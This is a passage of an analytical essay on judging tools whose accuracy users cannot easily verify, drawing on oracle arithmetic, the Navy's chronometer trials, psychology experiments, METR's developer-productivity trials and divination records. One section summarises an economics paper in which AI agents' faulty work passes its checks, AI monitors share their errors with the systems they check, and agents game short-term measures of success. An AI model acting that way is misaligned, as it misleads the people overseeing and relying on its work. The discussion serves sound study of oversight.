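For a tool that is right 55 per cent of the time, n is about 780 outcomes, so a ruler who consults his oracle once a month would need 65 years of complete records, longer than most reigns. At 60 per cent, n is about 194, or 16 years of records, and at 70 per cent it is about 47, or just under four years. The numerator hardly changes, so n depends almost entirely on the square of the tool's advantage over guessing, and halving that advantage makes the test about four times as long.

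These figures assume that every outcome becomes known. If only one in ten does, the ruler with the 55 per cent oracle needs 650 years. Replacing a weak tool with a slightly better one is even harder. Users need about 1,500 outcomes from each tool to distinguish one that is right 55 per cent of the time from one that is right 60 per cent.

Towns can gather evidence much faster by pooling their records. Sixty-five towns that each consult the same kind of oracle once a month could collect 780 outcomes in a year if they agreed on what counts as a success and reported their failures too. But one town's records benefit every other town, so no town has much reason to pay to collect them all.

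A firm's profits are a poor substitute for such records, because so many other things affect them. Suppose a tool adds one percentage point to a firm's yearly return, and yearly returns have a standard deviation of ten points. By the same standard of evidence, the firm would need nearly 800 years of accounts to detect the tool's effect, even if it knew exactly what its average return would have been without the tool. Selection across thousands of firms might still favour the tool, as Alchian argued, but no firm would learn from its own accounts that the tool was worth keeping.

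### The marine chronometer

The ship's clock is close to an ideal case for economic pressure. Its error is a quantity rather than a yes or no, so one comparison can show how unreliable it is, while an oracle's clients would need decades to learn the same about the oracle. If a clock gains a minute over a two-month voyage, the ship's calculated position is off by 15 nautical miles at the equator. After a landfall exposes the error, the navigator can work out the clock's daily gain and allow for it from then on. Captains also had an interest in not running aground. One might therefore expect them to have adopted good chronometers quickly once these existed.

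Ishibashi (2013), in *'A Place for Managing Government Chronometers'*, traces how the British Navy acquired its chronometers. The instrument dates from the 1760s, and James Cook proved its value on his Pacific voyages in the 1770s. Yet between 1770 and 1800 naval ships made only 28 voyages with one aboard, mostly on especially important expeditions. The main obstacle was the price. In 1803 a naval captain wrote to the watchmaker Thomas Earnshaw, praising his timekeepers but complaining that officers' pay was too low to buy them. He added that one branch of merchant shipping was far ahead of the Navy in navigation.

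He may have been thinking of the East India Company, which Royal Museums Greenwich describes as an early adopter of the new methods of finding longitude, when expert mariners still commonly trusted dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed, heading and time elapsed. The Company passed a resolution requiring the commanders of its own ships to report on their chronometers at the end of each voyage, and according to Royal Museums Greenwich, its committee minutes show that they did. This let the Company use what one captain had learned at a landfall when equipping other ships.

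Until 1815 fewer than 20 naval voyages a year carried an officially supplied chronometer. In 1831 more than 100 did, although naval spending in the 1820s was only about a quarter of its wartime level. (These counts leave out chronometers that officers owned privately, so they understate how many were in use.) A lack of money therefore does not fully explain the Navy's earlier difficulty. The way chronometers were bought had changed. A captain who bought his own paid the whole price, while much of the benefit went to the state that owned the ship. From 1821 the Admiralty, which ran the Navy, regularly bought chronometers and lent them to captains.

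In the same year, the Admiralty opened a depot at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich and invited makers to leave their chronometers there on trial. For several months, astronomers compared each entry with a clock they corrected every day by the stars. The Admiralty offered £300 for the best timekeeper of the year and £200 for the second best, and said it expected to buy at least ten a year. At least 82 makers took part between 1822 and 1835. In 1828, the busiest year, 38 of them entered 78 chronometers. Winners could call themselves "Maker to the Admiralty", which gave the public some reason to trust their other instruments.

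Until 1821, Arnold's firm had made more than 70 per cent of the Navy's chronometers. Ishibashi gives the Navy's stock in that year as both 90 and 140, and the 140 came from only nine makers. By 1835 the Navy had 356, and its purchases since 1821 had come from more than 50 makers. Arnold's firm made about 12 chronometers a year in the 1820s and 60 a year in the 1830s, when it also charged more competitive prices. It is hard to say how much of this change the trials caused, because the Navy was also buying more chronometers.

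The trials were themselves open to cheating. In 1833 a rival family of makers, the Molyneux, complained that a prize-winning chronometer with the name Webster on its dial really belonged to Parkinson and Frodsham. They accused the firm of entering at least eight instruments a year, when the rules allowed a maker one or two. The Astronomer Royal opened the clock and found "Frodsham" inscribed inside, so the third prize went to the Molyneux, who had come fourth. The Admiralty then made every entrant sign a declaration that the work was his own. At the next trial the third-placed chronometer again turned out to be someone else's work, and the Admiralty abolished the prizes. The astronomers had measured the clocks correctly both times, but hidden entries made the results less useful to buyers, who wanted to know whose next clock would be good. A maker who secretly enters eight clocks instead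 of two has four times as many chances to win by luck.

A clock might also behave differently after it left Greenwich. William Cox, who looked after Arnold's chronometers in Plymouth, told the Admiralty in 1825 that the jolting journey from Greenwich left none of them fit for immediate use. He warned that if the ship then sailed under cloud, nobody could detect the error. Cox had a reason to exaggerate, because he was asking for the job of running a depot in Plymouth, which he got. But the Astronomer Royal supported the proposal, and the Navy later kept chronometers at the port.

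More than half a century passed between the invention of the chronometer and its routine supply to naval ships, and competition among shipowners or captains was only partly responsible for the change. The Navy had to bring together an observatory that could measure quality and a buyer with enough ships to make the measurement worth paying for. Few tools that people cannot verify have either a way to measure their quality or a buyer that large.

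### Verification when answers become cheap

The chronometer was expensive to make but easy to check. AI may reverse that for many kinds of work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) starts from this idea and considers an economy in which AI agents carry out tasks with little instruction. It argues that human capacity to verify the results, rather than a shortage of intelligence, will limit how much such an economy can really produce.

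Their core model arranges all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest. The cost of automating task i is

c_A(i) = i / K

where K stands for computing power combined with the knowledge available to the system. The cost of verifying the task is

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

where w is the wage, t(i) is the time it takes for the truth about the result to emerge, and S is the stock of human experience. The truth can emerge in milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling, or in years for an investment in a new company. Firms automate a task when c_A is below the wage. They can afford to verify it when c_H is below a budget B, the most that anyone will pay for checking. As K grows, the first condition covers more and more tasks. The second improves only if people gain experience, the truth emerges sooner or somebody raises the budget.

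The measurability gap is the share of tasks that firms can afford to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose the wage is 1 and K is 0.4, so that firms automate 40 per cent of tasks, and people can afford to verify half of all tasks, spread evenly along the line. The gap is then minus 10 percentage points, which looks safe, but half of the automated tasks, or 20 per cent of all tasks, go unverified. If K doubles, the gap becomes plus 30 points and the unverified automated tasks rise to 40 per cent of the total. Catalini and colleagues accept that the gap can mislead in this way and identify the automated but unverifiable tasks as the real source of risk.

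Firms may still put agents to work on those tasks, because much of the harm falls on other people. Economists call such a cost an externality. The model measures it as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of agent labour in use, s is the share of it that people verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people intended. With 100 units of agent labour, half of it verified, and τ at 0.9, X is 5 units. Catalini and colleagues call it a "Trojan Horse" externality because the faulty work passes its tests and looks like the real thing.

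A firm in the model spends on verification only to reduce losses it will have to pay for. If it pays for a tenth of the harm it causes, spending £1 on checking that would prevent £5 of harm saves it only 50p, so it does not spend the pound. When firms pay for none of the harm, checking falls to the minimum. Catalini and colleagues predict a lemons market in agents' work, in which cheap unaudited output drives out careful work. Their remedies include strict liability and compulsory insurance, which are close to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's condition and have the same limitation, because a court can make a firm pay only for harm that someone discovers and traces back to it.

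In the model, verification also gets harder over time. People build up experience by doing the work, and it fades at a constant rate. If automation halves the time people spend practising and nothing replaces it, their experience eventually halves too, and the cost of verifying every task doubles. As early support, Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence that fewer people are learning the work, but it does not yet show that people are checking it less well.

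Firms could cheaply use AI to check AI instead. But the checker's errors would probably be correlated with those of the system it checks, so the share of work that appears verified would rise while its quality fell. The model represents this by multiplying the rate at which agents drift from human intentions by a factor "much greater than 1", whose size Catalini and colleagues assume rather than measure.

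They fear a "hollow economy", in which measured activity rises sharply while useful output and human control decline, until many hidden faults come to light together. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article from Catalini's own business school, Murray reports that Catalini compares this to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time. Murray also notes that companies often release AI-written code that nobody has been able to review line by line.

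These results depend heavily on several assumptions. The core model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, although all three would respond to events in a real economy. It also multiplies the wage by the whole delay before the truth emerges, on the grounds that an expert who approves a result is responsible for it until then. This suits someone who insures a bridge, but a long delay does not always mean a high cost. The error in a ship's chronometer might take months to emerge, but reading the clock at the harbour then cost almost nothing.

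The paper's treatment of unverified work is more questionable. Its equation for output counts only verified agent labour, so a correct answer that nobody checked adds nothing, even though a society benefits from a right answer whether or not anyone confirms it. The equation is also hard to reconcile with the hollow economy, where measured output is supposed to soar because of unverified work. The prediction of soaring output comes from the accompanying argument, not the equation.

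The core model isn't calibrated to data either. The curves in its diagrams are illustrations, and Catalini and colleagues describe its extensions, including the lemons market and the hollow economy, as sketches that still need a full formal treatment. The model therefore shows how unverified work could accumulate, but gives no estimate of how much there is or when it would become dangerous.

One of their historical examples points the other way. In 2021 the property company Zillow closed a business that had bought houses at prices its algorithm set too high. Zillow owned the houses, so the losses appeared in its own accounts and it abandoned the tool. Selection by results worked here much as Alchian described. The hollow economy requires losses that fall on someone else or stay hidden for much longer.

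Economists do not yet seem to have published a detailed criticism of the paper, which appeared in February 2026, but earlier work by Daron Acemoglu conflicts with one of its premises. Acemoglu, whom Catalini and colleagues cite, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.53 per cent over ten years. He expected hard-to-learn tasks to be difficult to automate, partly because they have no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. If he is right, firms will not want AI for many of the tasks that people cannot check, because it will not do them well enough. Catalini and colleagues expect agents to take on such tasks anyway, by learning to do well on short-term measures that resemble success.

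## Experiments on whether users can tell a good tool from a bad one

Economic theory can describe what happens if users fail to notice that a tool is bad, but we need experiments to find out when they fail. Experimenters can choose a tool whose real performance they know or can measure, and compare that performance with what users believe about it. The results vary a great deal with what users get to see.

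### A wheel that students improved without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and three colleagues published an experiment in which French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 different wheels. A wheel spins up more easily when its weights are close to the axle, but it gets a better start when some of the weight is high and towards the front, so the best wheel is a compromise between the two.

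The students worked in chains of five and had five attempts each. All but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The researchers paid students for their own results and for those of the next person in the chain, so everyone had a reason to pass on good wheels. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

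In the 14 chains where students passed on only wheels and speeds, the first students' final wheels took about 29 seconds to cover a metre, and the fifth students' took about 25. That closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap to the fastest possible speed. But the first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 on the test of understanding, and the fifth averaged 4.5. Students who guessed would have averaged about 3.3, since "no difference" was also a possible answer.

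In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, probably because they tried fewer wheels that would have shown them the other factor's effect.

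Researchers disagree about how little the students understood. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment with 90 people at the University of Gothenburg, which found similar gains in speed. Participants' written theories also improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs were unrelated to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed, because it asked people to compare pictures of wheels when they had practised building them. Both experiments found that the wheels improved, but the original finding that understanding did not is less secure.

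In both experiments, a computer timed the wheel on every run and immediately displayed the result. The students only had to read this number and keep the wheels that scored well, without judging the wheels themselves. Users of an oracle have no such measurement. The experiments show that people can do without understanding when they have immediate, accurate measurements, but they don't show that people can do without both.

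### Good feedback and too little exploration

People may fail to tell a good tool from a bad one even when they see a score after every attempt. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 480 people, which Derex also worked on. Participants gave coloured nutrients to nine plants on a screen and saw a score, with some random noise, after each of six attempts. A blue nutrient cost 2 units, a yellow one 6 and a red one 10. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, at a total cost of 18 units.

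Half the participants saw only grey plants, and the other half saw coloured ones. The colours made no difference to the scores, but they suggested an attractive strategy of matching nutrients to each plant's colour, such as feeding blue plants blue nutrients and purple plants a mixture of blue and red. At the prices above, matching every plant this way costs 98 units, more than five times as much as the best solution.

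The participants formed 40 chains of four generations, with three people in each generation. From the second generation on, each participant saw the final scores and written advice of three predecessors and chose one to learn from. Scores rose by about 17 points per generation with grey plants, from a starting level of about 660, and by about 3 points with coloured plants, which is indistinguishable from no change. The difference between the two trends was only just statistically significant for scores but much clearer for costs, which fell only when the plants were grey.

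People in both groups paid attention to the scores, choosing the highest-scoring predecessor 72 per cent of the time when the plants were grey and 78 per cent when they were coloured. Participants with grey plants experimented more, trying an average of 5.4 different solutions in six attempts, compared with 4.6 for those with coloured plants. Of the 240 solutions that people with coloured plants passed on, 38 were the same colour-matching scheme, while no solution with grey plants appeared more than seven times.

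A score shows how well a solution did, but not how well an untried alternative would have done. Saral and colleagues suggest that the appeal of such solutions helps explain why people kept up harmful practices such as bloodletting. The comparison slightly favors bloodletting, because the matching scheme fed every plant, so it was wasteful rather than useless.

### Remedies that do nothing

Psychologists have studied whether people can tell that a remedy is useless. A causal illusion is the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015, *Illusions of causality*). *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes the standard experiment. Volunteers see a series of imaginary patients who all have the same disease. They learn whether each patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered, then rate the drug's effectiveness,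 usually from 0 to 100. The experimenter makes patients recover equally often with and without the drug, so the right answer is that it does not work.

Suppose 100 patients have the disease and 80 of them take the drug:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Did not take it | 16 | 4 | 80% |

The usual measure of the drug's apparent effect, as *When Success Is Not Enough* explains, is the difference between the two rates:

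Δp = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without it) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

But 68 of the 100 cases in the table seem to favour the drug, because 64 patients took it and recovered and four did not take it and stayed ill. Only 32 cases seem to count against it. Someone who compared these totals, instead of the two recovery rates, would think the drug works. If only half the patients had taken it, or if only half had recovered, the totals would have been 50 and 50.

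People may not count cases in this way, but their errors follow a similar pattern. According to *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, the illusion is stronger when recovery is common and when people use the remedy often, especially when both are true. Colds and sore backs meet both conditions, since they usually get better and many sufferers take something for them.

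Users can make the illusion worse through their own choices. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* reports that when people in these experiments decide who receives the drug, they tend to give it in more than half of cases. A doctor who gives it to everyone has only the top row of the table and cannot calculate Δp. In related experiments, people who knew that a useless drug had side effects used it less and were less inclined to believe it worked. A harmless remedy may therefore keep its reputation longer than a harmful one, because people have little reason to stop taking it.

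Early reports can have a similar effect. In *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, participants played doctors treating a syndrome with a drug. The researchers told some of them that eight out of ten patients who took the drug had recovered, and told others the recovery rate among patients who had not taken it. The researchers argue that such information creates an illusion of causality partly by changing what people do, and therefore what evidence they see.

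It helps to know how often patients recover without treatment. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* (Blanco and Matute, 2019) reports two experiments that first trained people to expect either a high or a low rate of recovery. Those who expected most patients to recover anyway showed a weaker illusion than those who expected few to. Teaching can also help, though *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* claims only partial success. More practice with the same kind of evidence is less promising, since the illusion can survive extensive training.

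Volunteers have nothing at stake in these tasks, and some may give a useless drug a few points out of 100 because zero seems harsh. But that would not explain why the ratings change with the recovery rate. The experiments are easier than ordinary life in that they show people everything they need to get the answer right. A patient who takes a remedy for his own cold sees only one case and never learns how he would have done without it. *Reducing the causal illusion* notes that researchers have linked the illusion to the use of treatments such as homoeopathy, though this link does not show which came first.

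### One hose or two

An air conditioner seems much easier to judge than a drug, because its owner can feel whether the room is cool. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that buyers were still missing a serious fault in a popular portable model, which had an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 on Amazon. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought the fault was much smaller than Wentworth claimed.

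The air conditioner had only one hose. This kind draws in air from the room, uses some of it to carry away heat, and blows that hot air out of the window. That lowers the pressure indoors, so warm air leaks in from outside. A second hose avoids the problem by supplying outside air to carry the heat away. Wentworth believed that owners noticed the cold air in front of the machine but did not connect it with the warm air entering elsewhere. If buyers could not see the fault, manufacturers had little reason to fix it. He and Christiano cared about the example because it bore on whether people would notice and correct serious problems with AI.

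Christiano estimated the share of the cooling that a one-hose machine loses as

(T_outside − T_inside) / (T_exhaust − T_inside)

The denominator is proportional to the heat that each unit of exhaust air carries out, and the numerator to the heat that the replacement air brings in. If it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or 20 per cent. Christiano expected a loss of 25 to 30 per cent in practice, which meant that a second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by 33 to 43 per cent (1/0.75 = 1.33 and 1/0.7 = 1.43).

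Buyers who distrusted their own impressions could consult experts, but the expert evidence had weaknesses too. Wentworth (2022) explains in *Preregistration* that the official American efficiency rating gives 80 per cent of its weight to conditions in which outside air is only 3°F warmer than indoor air. With the exhaust and indoor temperatures above, the formula gives a loss of only 6 per cent in those conditions. Reviewers at the product-testing site Wirecutter found little difference between one-hose and two-hose machines, but they measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine.

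Wentworth decided to test his one-hose air conditioner by adding a second hose made of cardboard. He preregistered the test by publishing his method and forecast beforehand, which made it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. He was about 90 per cent confident that the second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50 per cent, and thought the difference would probably double.

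He reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) that both forecasts were wrong. With the fan on low, the temperature difference was 20.6°F with one hose and 22.7°F with two, a 10 per cent improvement. With the fan on high, it was 18.7°F with one hose and 22.2°F with two, a 19 per cent improvement.

Wentworth then argued that his measure had been poor. With the machine switched off, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than the air outside, perhaps because of cooler rooms next door, so much of the difference he had measured had other causes. He instead compared the room's temperature with the machine on and off. With the fan on high, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses cooled it by 5.1°F, about twice as much. He had not preregistered this analysis, and he warned readers to be suspicious of it.

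The result also depends on the method of correction, because it had become cooler outside by the time Wentworth took readings with the machine off. If one subtracts the 13.1°F from the original differences, the second hose improves cooling by about 62 per cent with the fan on high and 28 per cent with it on low. Christiano did not think the test should change his estimate much, but after discussing details he had overlooked, such as humidity, he raised his estimate of the loss from using one hose to between 35 and 40 per cent. This means a second hose would improve cooling by 54 to 67 per cent. He and Wentworth agreed that 10 per cent was too low, but the experiment could not settle the true figure.

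Critics replied that the cheaper machine worked. One calculated that it had cooled the room from an uncomfortable 73°F to about 66°F, which was colder than he would have wanted. But he overlooked the drop in temperature outside, and the room was nearer 69°F when Wentworth took the readings with the machine off. The test therefore gives little evidence of how either version would cope with a very hot room. The critics' broader point, which does not depend on that calculation, was that some people want a cheap machine for one hot week a year, and people who want something better can buy a two-hose model. However, a commenter found that only 3 of the 694 models labelled by number of hoses on a large Dutch shopping site had two.

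Wentworth thought these buyers were still making a mistake, because a second hose would add at most $20 to a machine that cost $300 to $500. An engineer objected that it would cost more, since making good use of the hose would mean redesigning the machine. Sales figures cannot show who is right, because buyers who don't care about the fault and buyers who don't know about it choose the same machine.

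The test involved one machine in one room, and Wentworth said he had picked the example because it suited his argument, so it is weak evidence about how common hidden faults are. But it shows how hard a comparison can be even when the result is a temperature that anyone can read. Owners could tell whether their room was comfortable, but Wentworth needed a set of thermometers and several tests to find out what a second hose would do, and even then he and Christiano could not agree on what the results meant.

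### Programmers who thought they were faster

Software developers who use AI have a similar problem, because they know how long a job took but not how long it would have taken without help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested their judgement in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

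Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. METR's estimate was uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent longer, but even the lower end was far from what the developers believed.

Screen recordings showed that when developers used AI, they spent less time writing code and more time writing instructions, waiting for the AI and reviewing its work. Perhaps an hour spent supervising feels shorter than an hour spent typing. The developers may also have valued something other than speed, such as less tiring work. That would be a reason to keep using a slower tool, but their estimates of time would still be wrong.

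The trial covered a small number of developers who knew their projects unusually well, and AI may have helped them less than it would help a newcomer. It also tested tools from early 2025, which much more capable ones have since replaced. Its lasting result is that skilled developers misjudged whether a tool saved them time, even after using it repeatedly in their own work.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described its problems in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Tasks now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4 per cent less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but considered its data weak evidence of how much.

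The main difficulty was selection. Some developers would not join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR was also paying $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150, which made recruiting harder. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. These were probably the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so leaving them out would make AI look less useful than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

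The missing tasks, which were partly due to growing reliance on AI, make the second trial harder to interpret than the first. Once people are unwilling to work without a tool, it is hard to compare their work with and without it.

### When personal experience is enough

Some tools, such as knives, are so useful that no trial is needed to show it. People can judge these tools from experience because the result appears at once, they have done the same job without the tool, and the difference is large.

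As with the oracles, a small advantage takes far more records to detect than a large one. Suppose a developer tosses a coin before each job to decide whether to use AI, then records how long the job takes. Jobs vary, and many take half or twice as long as a typical one. By the same standard of evidence, he would need about 30 jobs to detect a tool that halved his time. He would need about 450 to detect a difference of 20 per cent, which at two hours per job is more than five months of full-time work. Few people keep records for that long, so most have to rely on how the work felt.

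Assigning the tool by coin toss is still useful, because it keeps users from choosing the tool only for jobs that were going to go well anyway. It can also show whether a tool is useful when nobody can check its answers. A town could pick half its boundary disputes by lot, take those to an oracle, settle the rest some other way, and count how many in each group flared up again. It would learn whether the oracle kept the peace without finding out where the boundaries had been. But it would have to settle half its disputes without the oracle, and a town that believed in the oracle might refuse for the same reason that METR's developers held back their tasks.

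## Historical and ethnographic records of divination

People who relied on oracles did test them, but seldom in ways that could have shown they were useless. Divination means seeking hidden information by supernatural means, such as reading the cracks in a heated bone or watching whether a poisoned chicken dies. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, think every human society may have practised it. Records of divination cover centuries of reliance on tools that probably carried no information, a much longer period than any experiment could cover.

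### Shang oracle bones

From about 1250 to 1045 BC, the last kings of the Shang dynasty in northern China asked the spirits about rain, war, illness and childbirth. A diviner bored hollows in a turtle shell or the shoulder blade of an ox, then pressed a glowing brand into one of the hollows until the shell or bone cracked. The king announced what the crack meant, and scribes might later carve an account of the divination into the same piece. About 150,000 inscribed pieces have been found since 1899.

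A complete oracle bone inscription gives the date, the diviner's name, the question, the king's forecast and what happened afterwards. Scribes often left out the forecast and the outcome, according to Facts and Details' *Reading Oracle Bone Inscriptions*, which quotes the National Palace Museum in Taipei. When they did record an outcome, the king was nearly always right, which the sinologist Martin Kern calls "a statistical impossibility" in a chapter of *Coping with the Future* (Lackner, 2018). The rare exceptions all come from the reign of Wu Ding, early in the period.

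Selective recording could produce such a record without any foresight. Suppose a king's forecasts came true half the time, and his scribes recorded every success but only one failure in twenty. About 95 per cent of the outcomes recorded on the bones would then be successes.

The forecasts were also easy to count as correct. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Decoding history's bones*, describe a bone on which Wu Ding foresaw a disaster within ten days. Three days later a north wind blew during a sacrifice, and the court took this as confirmation. On another occasion the king said that it would rain on a *bing* day, the third day of the Shang ten-day week. It rained four times in the next eighteen days, but never on a *bing* day. Goldin, in *Patterns of Thought in the Chinese Bronze Age*, thinks the court probably considered the forecast accurate enough, since it did rain. The historian David Keightley,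 quoted in Online Clarity's *Oracle bones and remembering* (2014), noted that diviners seldom continued a record for so long. He joked that "Well, it did rain a lot" might have spared the king some embarrassment. Even on a strict reading, such a forecast could easily succeed by chance, because a month has three *bing* days. If rain falls on one day in five, at least one of the three will be wet about half the time.

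In the most famous apparent failure of divination, King Wu Ding forecast that it would be auspicious if his consort Lady Hao gave birth on a *ding* day and greatly auspicious if she did so on a *geng* day. She gave birth on a *jia* day, and the inscription records that "It was not auspicious; it was a girl." But the king had made no promise about *jia* days, so Goldin thinks his contemporaries would have considered the forecast accurate. The child's sex may not have been the reason the birth was inauspicious, since the record of another daughter's birth contains no such complaint.

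Scholars disagree about what the inscriptions were for. Kern argues that they were partly for show, to prove that the king could communicate with the spirits. Scribes carved some in large characters, filled some with colour, and often copied the same divination onto several bones. They dated the inscriptions only by a sixty-day cycle, so nobody could have worked out from the bones alone how well a king had forecast over the years. But one prince's household kept a collection of 2,452 divination accounts, and Schwartz (2020) argues in *How to Read an Oracle Bone from Huayuanzhuang East Pit H3* that its scribes meant people to read and consult them.

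The answers may also not have been random. Researchers have found no consistent relationship between the shape of a crack and the recorded answer. Goldin suggests, though he admits this is speculation, that the sound mattered instead. The diviner would look up when the bone cracked, and whatever he saw, perhaps a bird or a tree, guided his answer. If Goldin is right, diviners had a good deal of control over the result and could easily have delivered the answer the king expected. The answers would then have reflected what the people who ran the oracle knew, which might have been useful to the king but would not have given him an independent opinion.

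Later Chinese diviners had to meet only low standards of accuracy. Under a statute of the early Han dynasty, about 900 years after the Shang, a trainee could qualify at the lowest level by being right one time in six. On yes-or-no questions, someone who guessed would be right three times as often. One ancient text reports that even Confucius was right only 70 per cent of the time. People commonly blamed a failed divination on the diviner's lack of skill or moral faults, so a failure could ruin him without casting doubt on divination.

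### Rulers who tested their diviners

Assyrian kings had diviners put questions to the sun god. The diviner killed a sheep and compared the marks on its liver with long lists of omens. He often killed a second sheep to check the first answer.

An Assyrian text written in the voice of King Sennacherib describes a more elaborate check. His father Sargon had died in battle in 705 BC, and the Assyrians could not bury him at home. Sennacherib wanted to know which sin had caused this, so he divided his diviners into three or four groups and kept them from speaking to one another. All the groups answered that Sargon had offended the gods. Historians generally think the text was written after Sennacherib's death to support a later king's religious policy, so the test may never have taken place. Even so, it shows that an Assyrian writer understood why agreement between diviners who can talk to each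 other is poor evidence.

Three groups answering yes or no at random will all agree one time in four, and four groups will agree one time in eight. Unanimity would therefore have been only modest evidence even if the groups had been fully independent. They were not, because they had studied the same lists of omens and could tell from the question what the king suspected. Separating them prevented collusion but did not remove these other causes of correlated error.

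Herodotus tells how Croesus, the king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, tested seven oracles. He sent a messenger to each, with instructions to ask on the hundredth day after leaving what the king was doing at that moment. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron, which nobody was likely to guess. Delphi gave the right answer, and Croesus decided that the oracle of Amphiaraus had passed too. He then asked both whether he should make war on Persia. They replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked Persia and lost his own empire.

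Historians doubt that this happened either, but the test was well designed in one way. Croesus knew the right answer and the oracles did not, so a correct reply could hardly be luck, although a bribed messenger could explain it. The weakness was that he cared about next year's war, and an oracle able to find out what a king is cooking today may know nothing about that. He also accepted an answer that would fit either result of the war, so the oracle at Delphi could still claim to have been right. According to Herodotus, when Croesus complained, the priestess replied that he should have asked which empire the oracle meant.

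### The Azande poison oracle

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s and studied how they reasoned about an oracle. *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) describes how they gave chickens a poison called *benge* and asked the poison questions. A man whose wife was ill might ask whether a certain neighbour was bewitching her. The poison was supposed to kill the chicken if the neighbour was guilty and spare it if he was innocent.

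When the Azande put an important question to the poison oracle, they gave the poison to two chickens, one after the other. They reversed the sign for the second, so that if the first chicken had died, the second had to live to confirm the verdict. If both died or both lived, the results contradicted each other and the verdict was invalid.

This is a clever precaution, because it catches a poison so strong that it kills every bird or so weak that it kills none. But a poison that kills at random will often pass. If it kills each chicken with probability d, independently of the question, the chance of a valid verdict is

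d(1 − d) + (1 − d)d = 2d(1 − d)

A random oracle passes half the time if the death rate is 50 per cent, and 32 per cent of the time if it is 80 per cent. Valid guilty and valid innocent verdicts are always equally likely, so once the invalid verdicts are thrown out, the neighbour's chance of being found guilty is exactly one half, however strong the poison. The Azande procedure therefore removed the poison's bias without adding any information. Von Neumann later recommended the same method for getting fair results from a biased coin, which is to toss it twice, ignore the result if both tosses match, and otherwise use the first.

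The test could still have exposed a random oracle without anyone knowing who was a witch. Suppose an informative oracle gives the right sign for each chicken 90 per cent of the time. Its two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 per cent of cases. If the oracle were random, its answers would agree in at most 50 per cent of cases. By the detection arithmetic given earlier, about twenty double tests would usually be enough to distinguish the two. An agreement rate near half would be strong evidence that the answers were random. A high rate would not prove accuracy, since an operator who controlled the dose could produce it.

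The Azande had explanations for the poison oracle's contradictions that did not count against the oracle. Evans-Pritchard lists several. Someone might have gathered the wrong kind of poison, or the poison might have been too old. The operator might have broken a taboo, for example on sex or certain foods. A witch might have interfered, or the ghosts might have been angry. Anthropologists call these secondary elaborations, which explain a failure using other beliefs the users already hold. A contradiction could then become further evidence of witchcraft or of the importance of taboos.

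Laboratories also discard results when they suspect that a sample was contaminated, but a chemist can test a reagent on a substance whose composition is already known. The Azande tested their poison by checking that it killed some chickens and spared others, a test that a poison that killed at random would easily pass.

Even with a fair procedure, the way people used the oracle made false accusations likely. A sick man's family could ask about one neighbour after another. If each valid verdict has an even chance of being guilty, the chance of at least one guilty verdict among five neighbours is 31/32, or about 97 per cent.

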